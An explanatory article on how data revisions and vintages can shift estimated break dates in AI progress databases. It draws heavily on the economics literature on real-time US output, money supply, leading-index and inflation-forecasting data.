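# Data revisions in AI trend databases and the dating of changes in AI progress

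## What a data vintage is and how a revision can move a break date

A data revision is a change to a published figure. National statistical offices revise their estimates of output, employment and trade as they receive more complete data, and research groups that track artificial intelligence also revise their figures. These groups keep databases of AI models that list each model's release date, developer, training computation and scores on standard tests. The largest public database, from the research group Epoch AI, covers more than 3,500 models from 1950 to the present.

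Analysts use these databases to measure how fast AI is progressing and whether the pace has changed. If it has, they want to know the break date, the date at which the trend changes slope. The break date matters because people look for causes near it, such as a new training method or a surge in spending. A cause that could explain a break in January may not explain one in June.

The historical data in AI trend databases keep changing because maintainers add old models late, recalculate estimates, move entries between categories and sometimes refit a whole index. An acceleration that stands out in today's data may have looked weaker, or been absent, in the data available at the time. Economists have worked on the same problem in their own statistics for decades. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, traces the work back to a 1955 paper by Gartaganis and Goldberger, who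 found that the gap between US gross national product and gross national income had different statistical properties after a 1954 revision.

### Vintages and the revision triangle

A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. The term comes from economics. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) used it for the information available at a particular date and called a collection of vintages a real-time data set.

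Economists usually arrange such a collection in a triangle. The table below does this for an invented index of AI capability with one reading every six months. Each row is an observation date, and each column is a publication date.

| Date observed | Aug 2024 | Feb 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 (t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jul 2023 (t = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jan 2024 (t = 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
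| Jul 2024 (t = 3) | **4** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Jan 2025 (t = 4) | – | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| Jul 2025 (t = 5) | – | – | **8** | 8 |

Each column is one vintage. Someone who downloaded the index in February 2025 got only the five numbers under that heading. Each row follows the value for one date through successive vintages. The bold figures on the diagonal are first releases, the earliest values the keepers published for those dates. A revision is a change to a published value, as when the keepers corrected the July 2024 reading from 4 to 3 in November 2025. Real triangles have the same form. In Croushore's example, US output for the third quarter of 1965 is 609.1 billion dollars in the November 1965 vintage and 613.0 billion three months later.

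The last column is the latest vintage, the only one most users see. Fernandez, Koenig and Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy (2012) note in *Real-Time Historical Dataset Enhances Accuracy of Economic Analyses* that traditional research on revised data uses only that column. If a database overwrites its own entries, nobody can reconstruct the triangle unless somebody has saved copies. A change log can't replace those copies if, like Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it lists changes to documentation and display but not to individual values.

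Even within one column, the figures vary in quality. Clements and Galvão (2018) describe this in terms of data maturity. Figures for a decade ago have typically gone through many rounds of revision, while those for the very recent past are first releases or close to it. Anyone looking for a recent change in trend is therefore comparing figures at different stages of revision.

### Kinds of revision

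A late entry is an older model that the database's maintainers add after analysts have already studied its release period. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days, according to *Inclusion*, a page of its database's documentation, but less prominent ones may take months. The effects can be seen in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which takes its counts of "notable" models from Epoch's database. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) listed 87 notable models for 2023, of which 51 came from industry, 15 from academia and 21 from collaborations between them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 55 industry models for 2024, or 90.16 per cent of the total, which implies 61 models in all. The first published count for 2025 was 95. These first published counts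 fall by about 30 per cent from 2023 to 2024, then rise by more than half in 2025.

The latest vintage shows no rebound. A chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows 119 models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The 2025 edition suggested causes for the 2024 drop, including larger training runs and the growing complexity of the technology, and the drop remains in the newer data, at about 18 per cent. The further decline in 2025 is much less certain, because it amounts to three models and the count for 2024 rose by 37 in the eleven months between the two snapshots of the database. Both editions warn in a footnote that their yearly counts may not match those in the previous year's edition because of continual additions to the database.

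Reclassification changes the category, version or date under which an existing entry counts. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older document, treated a model as highly cited, and therefore notable, if it had more than 1,000 citations. By June 2026, the threshold in the documentation was 5,000. A model with 2,000 citations that meets no other criterion for notability is therefore notable under the old threshold but not the new one. Similarly, if a database's maintainers decide to date a model from its preview instead of its general release, its point moves to an earlier date on the chart.

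Re-estimation means recalculating a value using new evidence, a corrected method or a refitted statistical model. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used for training, so Epoch AI estimates it from details such as the hardware and the length of the run. The database labels a record "Confident" if the estimate should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Better information could therefore move a speculative entry of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to anywhere from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶.

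A change of definition changes what a figure measures. One example is OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects the sales of a recent period over a full year. In April 2026 Semafor put it at around 25 billion dollars. At the start of September OpenAI was on track to exceed 40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Later that month Axios and other outlets reported 70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as 50 billion and explained that the 70 billion came from information for investors who wanted a figure calculated by the method of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, with partner sales counted in full. When a customer pays 100 dollars for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full 100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI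 records only its own share of certain partner sales.

Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and neither figure is a miscount. But if someone adds the 70 billion to a series that follows OpenAI's own method, the series runs 25, 40, 70. It then shows a rise of 15 billion in about five months followed by 30 billion within one, which looks like a sharp acceleration. With OpenAI's method used throughout, the last number is 50. Outsiders can hardly predict how much a change of method will shift a figure. The change raised OpenAI's figure by 40 per cent, whereas a source told Axios that moving Anthropic the other way, from gross to net, would lower its revenue by only about 6 to 10 per cent.

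### The frontier series and the two-segment trend

Many studies of AI progress track only the best model available at each date. They use a frontier series, the running maximum of the data, which keeps a model only if it beats every earlier one. Suppose four models come out in January, April, July and October with scores of 10, 14, 12 and 16. The frontier series is 10, 14, 16, because the July model scored lower than the April one.

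Revisions affect a frontier series in a lopsided way. If the keepers discover a forgotten model from March with a score of 9, the frontier stays as it was, although the count of models and their average score both change. If the forgotten model scored 15, it enters the frontier and the April model drops out. A late entry can raise the frontier or leave it alone, and can never lower it. Re-estimation works in both directions: an estimate that is too high hides every lower-scoring model that follows, until a real record passes it, and correcting the estimate brings the hidden models back. Since a frontier series has few points, each one carries a lot of weight. (Epoch AI uses "frontier" more loosely, for any model in the top ten by training compute at its release.)

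To date a change of pace, an analyst can fit a trend with two straight segments that meet at the break:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − k)

Here t is time and y is the reading, usually on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The level at t = 0 is a, and the slope before the break is b. The last term is zero until the break date k, then changes the slope to b + c, so a positive c means an acceleration.

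Least squares picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between readings and trend. For any fixed k, this is an ordinary regression with three unknowns. The analyst repeats it for every possible k and keeps the k that gives the smallest sum. The chosen k can fall between two readings.

### One revised reading, worked through

The August 2025 vintage of the invented index has readings of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 at t = 0 to 5, where one unit represents a doubling of whatever the index measures. The first three readings lie on the line y = t, the last three lie on y = 2t − 2, and the two lines cross at t = 2. With a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and k = 2, the formula reproduces every reading (at t = 5, for example, 0 + 5 + 3 = 8), so the squared error is zero. The slopes of 1 and 2 mean that the measured quantity doubled every six months until January 2024 and every three months after that.

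In November 2025 the keepers change the fourth reading from 4 to 3 and leave the others alone. The series is now 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 8. Suppose the break lies somewhere between t = 2 and t = 3. Then the early segment has to fit 0, 1, 2, which it does exactly with y = t. The late segment has to fit 3, 6, 8 at t = 3, 4, 5. The least-squares slope through these three points is (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5 and the line passes through their average, 17/3 at t = 4, which gives

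y = 17/3 + 2.5(t − 4) = 2.5t − 13/3.

The late line meets the early line where t = 2.5t − 13/3, which gives t = 26/9, or about 2.89. This is between 2 and 3, as assumed, so the two lines form a valid two-segment trend, and no other break in that interval fits better. The late readings differ from the late line by −1/6, 1/3 and −1/6, and the squares of these differences add up to 1/6.

The best-fitting break gives a squared error of 0.167. Keeping the break at its old place, t = 2, raises the error to 0.73, more than four times as much. A break at t = 1 or t = 4 gives 1.6, and a single straight line gives 2.53. A break at exactly t = 3 gives 0.175, so the data provide little basis for choosing between it and the best one.

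The best break has moved by 8/9 of a half-year, a little over five months, from January to June 2024. The slope after it has risen from 2 to 2.5, or from a doubling every three months to one every 2.4 months. One downward correction has made the acceleration look later and stronger, even though a lower reading might suggest slower progress. The corrected value of 3 sits exactly on the old trend, so that trend seems to have lasted longer. The index still reaches 6 and 8 on the same dates, so it has to climb faster after the later break.

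The effect of a revision on the break date depends on which reading changes and in which direction. In the next table, each row after the first shows the original series with one reading changed by one unit.

| Readings | Best break (t) | Slope before | Slope after | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, **3**, 6, 8 | 26/9 ≈ 2.89 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| 0, 1, 2, **5**, 6, 8 | 14/9 ≈ 1.56 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
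| 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, **7** | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.30 |

Lowering the last reading moves the break earlier and weakens the acceleration, while lowering the fourth reading by the same amount does the opposite. An analyst who knows only that a database's values were revised down slightly therefore cannot tell which way the break will move.

Six readings are very few for fitting a formula with four unknowns, so a single correction would usually move the break less in a longer series. But the size of the correction is ordinary. One unit here is a factor of two, and Epoch AI's most reliable class of compute estimates allows for errors of a factor of three.

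### Real-time and pseudo-real-time evaluation

Someone who has built a method for detecting when AI progress speeds up may want to test how it would have performed in the past. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, distinguish two ways to do this. In a real-time evaluation, the tester gives the method the vintage that was available at each past date. In a pseudo-real-time evaluation, the tester takes the latest vintage and cuts it off at each past date. The second approach is appealing largely because it needs only one download.

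The triangle shows where real-time and pseudo-real-time tests differ. In August 2024 the index values were 0, 1, 2, 4. The newest was one unit above the old line, so a sensitive method might have signalled a break. A pseudo-real-time test for the same month takes the November 2025 column and cuts it after July 2024, which leaves 0, 1, 2, 3, a straight line with no break. For February 2025, the real vintage puts the break exactly at January 2024. The truncated one, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, puts it no earlier than July 2024 and cannot determine the date, because any break from then until just before January 2025 fits without error.

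Cutting off the later dates removes later readings but keeps later corrections to the earlier ones, so a test meant to use only what was known in August 2024 will include a correction from November 2025. The cut keeps any model released in 2024 but added to the database in 2026. Hindsight can also affect which models are selected, because a paper needs time to collect the 5,000 citations that make a model notable in Epoch AI's database, and Stanford HAI notes that academic work in particular often takes longer to gain recognition. A 2026 list of notable models, cut off at the end of 2024, will therefore include some that nobody could have picked out in 2024.

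The harm from using revised data varies. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that it may exaggerate how well a method performs. For example, Fernandez and colleagues report that the exchange rate of the British pound is predictable over short horizons with revised data but not with real-time data. Croushore and Stark, however, found little difference on average when they ran a simple forecasting model for US output growth on both kinds of data, moving forward one quarter at a time from 1965. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with the latest vintage, though the errors for particular periods, such as 1976, could differ considerably. Such differences can average out over three decades, but they matter more for a break date, which depends on a handful of readings around one moment.

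A real-time test still needs a value to treat as correct. Croushore accepts that the latest vintage may be the best overall measure of the truth, but thinks it is a poor standard for judging old forecasts, because forecasters cannot be expected to foresee how statisticians will redefine a variable years later. Croushore would usually compare forecasts with early releases, or with the last vintage before a redefinition. On that principle, an analyst who forecast in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be 50 billion dollars at the end of September, on the company's usual accounting, was right, even if newspapers were printing a different figure that month.

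## US output statistics and what their saved editions show

Croushore and Stark built their real-time data set at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They began saving new figures in 1991, but their first vintage is from November 1965, so student interns typed in most of the data from old printed documents. These were mainly back issues of the *Survey of Current Business*, the journal of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts.

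Each vintage holds the data an economist could have had on the 15th day of the middle month of a quarter. The project grew partly out of research on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members forecast at about that time. The August 1968 vintage, for example, gives output for every quarter from the start of 1947 to the middle of 1968. Other variables include the components of output, such as consumption, investment and trade, as well as the money supply, bank reserves, unemployment, consumer prices and two interest rates.

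The figures were hard to date because old publications often printed a revised number without its release date. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, explain that they left out any doubtful figure until they could establish when it was released. To catch typing errors, they plotted the series to look for implausible values and added up the components of real output, which summed to the total before 1996.

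A saved vintage also preserves the definitions of its time. Until the end of 1991, the headline measure of US output was gross national product (GNP), which counts what US residents and their property produce anywhere. It then became gross domestic product (GDP), which counts production inside the country. Croushore and Stark kept whichever was the headline measure in each vintage, so differences between a 1990 vintage and a 1994 one reflect both revisions and the switch from GNP to GDP. The Philadelphia Fed still updates its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* at the end of each month.

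### One quarter over twenty-three years

The BEA publishes an advance estimate of output about one month after a quarter ends, a second estimate a month later and a third a month after that. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) explain in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* that the BEA bases the earliest estimates on partial data and projects trends where data are missing. Annual updates add sources that become available later, such as tax records. About every five years, a benchmark (or comprehensive) revision also changes definitions and methods. According to the BEA, the scope of the changes and the period open to revision both widen with each stage.

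The three monthly estimates are often close together. For the first quarter of 2022 they were −1.4, −1.5 and −1.6 per cent at an annual rate, as Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, report. Larger changes tend to come later. Croushore and Stark followed real output growth in the first quarter of 1977 through 93 quarterly vintages, in which it took these values:

| Vintage | Growth in 1977 Q1 (%, annual rate) | Reason for the change |
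|---|---|---|
| May 1977 | 5.2 | First release |
| August 1977 | 7.5 | Annual revision |
| August 1978 | 7.3 | New data, including tax returns |
| August 1979 | 8.9 | More new data |
| Late 1980 | 9.6 | Benchmark revision |
| August 1982 | 8.9 | Minor change |
| February 1986 | 5.6 | Benchmark revision |
| Late 1991 | 6.0 | Benchmark revision |
| February 1996 | 5.3 | Benchmark revision |
| May 1997 | 4.9 | Adjustment to new data on wealth |
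| Early 2000 | 5.0 | Slight upward revision |

The first and last values differ by 0.2 points, but for several years in between, the official figure was more than three points higher. The largest single change, from 8.9 to 5.6 per cent, came almost nine years after the quarter ended. Anyone who compared only the first and last values might conclude that the first release had been nearly right all along.

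This quarter was an extreme case. Fixler and colleagues compared advance estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest values and found that the average revision to real growth was 0.00 percentage points, so the early estimates were neither too high nor too low overall. The average size of a revision, ignoring its sign, was 1.21 points, and the standard deviation was 1.56. For growth not adjusted for inflation, the average size was 0.47 points between the advance and second estimates and 0.34 between the second and third. It rose to 0.75 between the third estimate and the first annual update, when much better data arrive.

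The size of revisions can change over time. Around 2015 the Census Bureau began delivering foreign trade figures in time for the advance estimate. The average revision to export growth between the advance and second estimates then fell from 1.69 points in 2010–2014 to 0.42 in 2015–2019, according to Fixler and colleagues. An error band calculated from the earlier period would have been about four times too wide for the later one.

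Revisions can also make old decisions look strange. Croushore and Stark point out that in early October 1992, when US policymakers were considering ways to stimulate the economy, the official data showed growth of 2.9 per cent in the first quarter of that year and 1.5 per cent in the second. By May 2000 those figures had been revised to 4.3 and 4.0 per cent, which make a stimulus seem unnecessary.

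### Why a benchmark revision can change decades of growth

An annual update mostly corrects data for recent quarters, while a benchmark revision can change how the BEA calculates every quarter. In October 1999 the BEA began counting software bought by businesses and government as investment rather than as an office expense. Output includes investment but excludes the inputs that firms use up in production, so software that firms had bought years earlier now counted toward the total. The revision as a whole raised average growth over the previous two decades.

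The choice of prices also affects the growth of real output, which is a sum of quantities, each valued at a fixed price. Suppose an economy produces only computers and food. From one year to the next, computer output doubles from 10 units to 20 while food output stays at 90. Every unit costs one dollar in the first year, and the price of a computer then falls to 50 cents. The same quantities show output growing by 10 per cent at first-year prices, from 100 to 110 dollars, but by only 5.3 per cent at second-year prices, from 95 to 100 dollars.

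Before 1996 the BEA valued the whole series, back to 1947, at the prices of a single base year. Whenever it moved the base year forward, growth rates changed throughout the series, with the worst distortions far from the base year. In January 1996 it switched to chain weighting. This method calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years at both years' prices, takes the geometric mean and links the means into a series. In the example, the mean is √(1.100 × 1.053) = 1.076, or growth of 7.6 per cent. The base year now only sets the units, so moving it doesn't change growth rates.

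Croushore and Stark compared average growth over five-year periods in vintages from just before each benchmark revision. Four of their periods show the effect of the change in 1996. (The August 1999 vintage is too early to include the new treatment of software.)

| Period (fourth quarter to fourth quarter) | November 1995 vintage | August 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1959 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1964–1969 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
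| 1984–1989 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1989–1994 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The revision raised growth in the older periods and lowered it in the most recent one. The measured slowdown between the late 1980s and the early 1990s therefore grew from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. An economist looking for a break around 1989 would have found one almost twice as large in the newer vintage, and much of the difference came from a new method of adding up output. Business investment growth in 1989–1994 was revised down even more, from 5.7 to 2.7 per cent a year, largely because the old method had valued the rapidly growing output of computers at outdated high prices.

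A newer vintage is not better for every purpose. Croushore and Stark (2002) argue in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?* that someone studying the 1970s and 1980s might have done better with a vintage from the 1980s than with one from the early 1990s, whose base year was further from the period. They distinguish structural revisions, which change definitions or methods, from information-based revisions, which come from better source data. A benchmark revision usually contains both, and the published totals do not separate them.

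### News and noise

If revisions followed a pattern, users could correct a first release before the statisticians did. Mankiw and Shapiro tested for such a pattern in 1986 by comparing two models of how the first release, f, relates to the final value, y, where the revision is r = y − f.

In the news model, the first release is an efficient forecast of the final value, which means that it makes full use of the information available at the time:

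y = f + v, with v uncorrelated with f

The term v stands for what the statisticians could not yet know. In the noise model, the first release is the final value plus a measurement error, such as one from a small sample or a clerical mistake:

f = y + e, with e uncorrelated with y

The news and noise models differ on whether first releases vary more or less than final values. If revisions are news, Var(y) = Var(f) + Var(v). First releases then vary less because, like any good forecast, they leave out the surprises. If revisions are noise, Var(f) = Var(y) + Var(e), so first releases vary more, and later revisions remove the excess.

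Two regressions test the models directly:

r = α + βf + error (news implies α = 0 and β = 0)

r = γ + δy + error (noise implies δ = 0, and also γ = 0 if the measurement errors average zero)

If the noise model is true, the slope in the news regression is β = −Var(e)/Var(f). For example, if final growth rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and the measurement error has one of 2, β is −4/(16 + 4), or −0.2. The expected revision to a first release 5 points above average is then a reduction of 1 point. If the news model is true, the best prediction of the revision is zero, so the first release needs no adjustment, and the noise regression has a positive slope, δ = Var(v)/Var(y).

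Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, applied these ideas to US output growth from 1976 to 1982. They used special BEA series with constant definitions to keep changes of definition out of the comparison. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 points in the BEA's internal estimate 15 days before the end of the quarter to 4.0 in the estimate 15 days after it and 4.6 in the final figures, as the news model predicts. When they regressed the total revision on the 15-day estimate, the slope was −0.01, practically zero. Interest rates, share prices and the season did not help to predict revisions either.

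One small revision, between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was predictable. The sample had only 28 quarters, and when Mankiw and Shapiro used a sample starting in 1968 instead, some tests rejected the news model. They suspected this happened because older figures had been converted to the new definitions, but they acknowledged that the BEA's methods might have improved.

Revisions that reflect new information can still be large. Revisions to real growth between the 15-day estimate and the final value had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. When the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18 per cent chance that the final figure would exceed 2 per cent. Correcting the first release for past errors could not have reduced that uncertainty.

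Early figures for the US money supply fitted the noise model better. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that this difference arose from how the two agencies worked. BEA staff met to review and adjust the output estimates before release, which could bring the estimates close to an efficient forecast. The Federal Reserve both measured and controlled the money supply, so it may have been reluctant to use its judgment when measuring it.

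Croushore and Stark repeated the tests on a longer period, 1965 to 1995, and left the structural revisions in. The standard deviations of quarterly growth, in percentage points, were:

| Stage of the data | Real output | Real consumption | Nominal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 3.56 | 3.40 | 3.63 |
| One year later | 3.79 | 3.57 | 3.98 |
| Three years later | 3.76 | 3.17 | 4.07 |
| November 1998 vintage | 3.89 | 3.10 | 4.32 |

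All three series became more variable in the first year, as the news model predicts. Consumption then became less variable, which suggests that later revisions removed noise, while nominal output (before adjustment for inflation) became still more variable. Revisions to real output showed signs of both news and noise. The first-year revision was clearly news, with a correlation of 0.02 with the first release and 0.35 with the revised value. The revision over the next two years was negatively correlated with the earlier figures, which is a sign of noise, and the last revision looked like news again.

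Croushore and Stark conclude that revisions after the first year are hard to characterise, at least for real variables, because each benchmark revision makes different changes. A forecaster can estimate how much a first release is likely to be revised within a year, but has much less basis for predicting how the next change of method will alter a decade of data.

### Which published results depended on the vintage

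The same paper, which Croushore and Stark published as a journal article in 2003, reran three well-known studies on several vintages.

Kydland and Prescott's 1990 account of business cycles held up after the data were revised. They had removed the slow-moving trend from each variable and measured how the remaining fluctuations moved together. The correlation between output and the price level stayed negative, at −0.56 in the February 1990 vintage, −0.48 in the 1994 vintage and −0.66 in the 1998 vintage. The correlation between output and consumption stayed between 0.82 and 0.88. Croushore and Stark suggest, plausibly, that this is because most revisions to the level of these variables are slow-moving too, so removing the trend also removes much of the revision.

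A test of consumer behaviour that Hall published in 1978 gives a different result with revised data. The theory he tested says that households plan their spending over a lifetime and change it only when they learn something new. If so, last quarter's consumption should help to predict this quarter's, but data from earlier quarters should add nothing. With the May 1977 vintage, Croushore and Stark got a p-value of 0.17 for the earlier quarters, so the data did not contradict the theory. With the February 1998 vintage and the same sample dates, the p-value was 0.02, low enough to reject the theory at the usual 5 per cent level.

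The p-value fell gradually across successive vintages but dropped below 0.05 only when the BEA introduced chain weighting. This isn't conclusive evidence against Hall, because chain weighting uses prices from neighbouring years. A quarter's figure can therefore contain information from later in the year, and this alone may make consumption look predictable. Seasonal adjustment had a similar effect in the older data. Croushore and Stark therefore see no obviously best vintage for the test, although extending the sample to 1997 strengthened the rejection.

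The third study, by Blanchard and Quah in 1989, held up in part. It split economic shocks into supply shocks, which affect output permanently, and demand shocks, whose effect fades. The estimated responses had the same general shape in each vintage, but the response to a demand shock was sometimes five times as large with 1998 data as with 1988 data. One coefficient in the model fell from 4.62 in the 1988 vintage to 2.45 in the 1993 vintage and 0.63 in the 1998 vintage.

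The revisions did not look large enough to cause this. Croushore and Stark traced the problem to the estimation method, which used one variable as a stand-in for another. The correlation between the two was only 0.04 in the 1988 vintage and 0.08 in the 1993 vintage, so the data contained very little information about the coefficient, and small changes in the data could change its estimate a lot. In the 1998 vintage the correlation was 0.23. An economist could have found the weakness in 1988 by checking that correlation.

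### Machine-learning forecasts on real-time data

In *Forecasting in the Fog* (August 2026), Agyekum and Obese examine whether machine learning still forecasts inflation better than older methods when it uses only the data available at the time. They used ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archive that stores each published value with its release date. For observations from 2000 to 2026, they counted an average of 12.9 revisions to each payroll figure, 10.3 to each figure for real output and 5.0 to each value of the consumer price index. The revisions to consumer prices were very small, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points in yearly inflation.

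The paper reports a standard deviation of 4.51 points for revisions to yearly growth in real output, and a largest revision of 15.1 points. These numbers are too large to be real revisions to growth. Fixler and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.56 points for revisions to annualised quarterly growth, which normally fluctuates more than growth over a full year. Croushore and Stark reported in 2000 that the largest revisions to one-year growth since 1965 were a little over 3.5 points.

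A change of price base would explain the excess. Suppose output is 100 in 2012 dollars and does not grow over the next year, but the BEA switches to 2017 dollars, in which the same output is 108. Growth calculated from the first release for each year would then appear to be 8 per cent. Revised data put both years in the same dollars and show no growth, so the apparent revision is −8 points. The error lasts four quarters, until both first releases are in 2017 dollars.

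The BEA changed the base year in 2003, 2009, 2013, 2018 and 2023, which would affect about 20 of the roughly 100 quarters in the sample. If each change added 9 points to apparent growth, roughly the average rise in prices between one base year and the next, the mean revision would be −1.8 points and the standard deviation 3.6. The paper reports a mean of −1.76 and a standard deviation of 4.51. Differences in the size of the base-year effect, together with ordinary revisions, could explain the higher standard deviation.

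The other series fit this explanation. The price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) also has a base year, but its level drops when the base moves forward, so the false revisions should be positive. Their reported mean is +1.44 points, with a standard deviation of 3.18. Payrolls have no price base, and their revisions have a standard deviation of only 0.40. Agyekum and Obese use yearly growth to avoid breaks in the base year, but that works only if both levels come from the same vintage.

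The forecasting results depend less on these figures, because the target is consumer price inflation. The main traditional benchmark was the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from its current rate and from unemployment. Among the four machine-learning methods, the best was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The typical forecast errors, in percentage points, were:

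| Forecast horizon | Phillips curve, real-time | Phillips curve, revised | Gradient boosting, real-time | Gradient boosting, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6 months | 1.40 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 12 months | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

Gradient boosting had no advantage at three months, when assuming that inflation would stay the same did better than either method. At the longer horizons its lead was slightly larger with real-time data, so it did not come from hindsight. But the lead is statistically weak. Agyekum and Obese made twelve comparisons between a machine-learning method and the Phillips curve, and only one was significant even at the 10 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Inflation is also an easy case, since consumer price index figures are hardly revised after publication.

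In Agyekum and Obese's paper, a random forest, another method that combines many decision trees, relied on PCE inflation more than on any other input when it had revised data. With real-time data, PCE inflation mattered only a twentieth as much and ranked sixth of nine. They conclude that the model's reliance on PCE inflation is largely a product of hindsight. If their real-time series mixes price bases, a simpler explanation is that the forest learned to give little weight to an input that seemed to collapse for a year after each change of base. The same fault could explain why an ordinary regression with all nine inputs had a typical error at twelve months of 2.17 points with real-time data and 1.78 with revised data.

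Recalculating each growth rate from two levels in the same vintage would show which explanation is right. The Philadelphia Fed's files of first, second and third releases list growth rates instead of levels, so users never have to divide a figure from one vintage by one from another.

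## Recession signals tested on the data of the time

Spotting a recession is much like spotting a change in the pace of AI progress, because both require judging from a few recent, unrevised figures whether a trend has turned. In the United States, economists can later check their judgment of a recession against official dates. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each recession began and ended. It calls the last month of an expansion the peak and the last month of a recession the trough. Economists have looked for faster signals because the committee is slow to announce recessions. From 1979 to 2021, it announced them an average of 6.3 months after they began, according to calculations in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026).

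### The leading index before and after revision

The composite leading index combines monthly series that tend to fall before the economy does, such as building permits, share prices and new orders for equipment. The US Commerce Department published it until the Conference Board, a business research group, took over in the 1990s. In the October 2002 vintage of the data, the index turned before the economy at every peak and trough since 1959.

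Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested whether the index would have helped a forecaster at the time. They collected the monthly vintages of the index from December 1968 to 1988. For each month, they estimated a forecasting equation for industrial production on the data up to that month and made a forecast. Their benchmark was an equation that used only past production. The revised index gave clearly better forecasts than the benchmark, but the advantage disappeared when they used the index as first published, and in many cases the benchmark did best.

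McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), who both worked at the Conference Board, extended the same vintages to 2002 in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. They forecast a broader measure of current activity, which combines employment, income, sales and industrial production. They used 36 equations that looked one, three or six months ahead, and averaged their results. The table shows the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100,000.

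| Forecast period | No leading index | Revised index | Index as published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1988 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| 1989–2002 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

In the earlier period, the revised index cut the squared error by 37 per cent and the published index cut it by 8 per cent. About four-fifths of the apparent benefit therefore came from information that forecasters did not have at the time. In one equation for growth over nine months, the revised index cut the error by 40 per cent, while the published index raised it by 3 per cent. McGuckin and Ozyildirim still consider the results favourable to the index, since even the published version improved 30 of the 36 equations.

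### Choosing the components afterwards

Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the revised index did well partly because its compilers had chosen the components with past recessions in mind. The compilers have changed the list many times. In a review in 1973–75, they added the real money supply after evidence had built up that it tended to fall before recessions. In 1996 they added the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates and dropped an index of materials prices. After such a change, they recalculate the weights, which keep the more volatile components from dominating. They also recalculate the index's past values with the new list, so the revised index partly reflects the recessions it appears to predict.

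Suppose the compilers of a recession index have 40 candidate series, each with a 50 per cent chance of falling before any given recession, purely by luck. After five recessions, they can expect seven or eight of the series to have fallen before at least four of them. An index made from those series would have an excellent record but no ability to predict the sixth recession. Real candidates do better than chance, because there are economic reasons to expect orders to fall before output, but luck still makes the selected series look more reliable than they are.

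The 1996 change removed two false alarms from the historical record. Levanon, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Revisions of The Conference Board Leading Economic Index*, later replaced the money supply with a new index of credit conditions for data from 1990 onwards and kept the money supply for earlier years. The revised index's record of the years before the 2008 financial crisis therefore includes a component added after the crisis.

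Researchers disagree about how much reselection explains. McGuckin and Ozyildirim argue that most changes to the list had other causes, such as better statistics or the loss of a series, and that nobody ran formal exercises to fit the index to past recessions. They also compared the lists from before and after the 1996 change. On revised data for 1989–1996, the old list cut the squared error by 27 per cent and the new one by 21 per cent, whereas the new list should have done better if the keepers had picked it to fit those years. On real-time data for 1989–2002, the new list cut the error by 12 per cent, while the old one made it 2 per cent worse.

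This is decent evidence about the 1996 change, but it doesn't test the earlier ones, which fell within Diebold and Rudebusch's sample. It also shows that ordinary revisions to the components were enough, without any reselection, to make the index look more useful than it was in real time. With the old list held fixed throughout 1989–2002, the index still cut the error by 14 per cent on revised data but had no value on real-time data.

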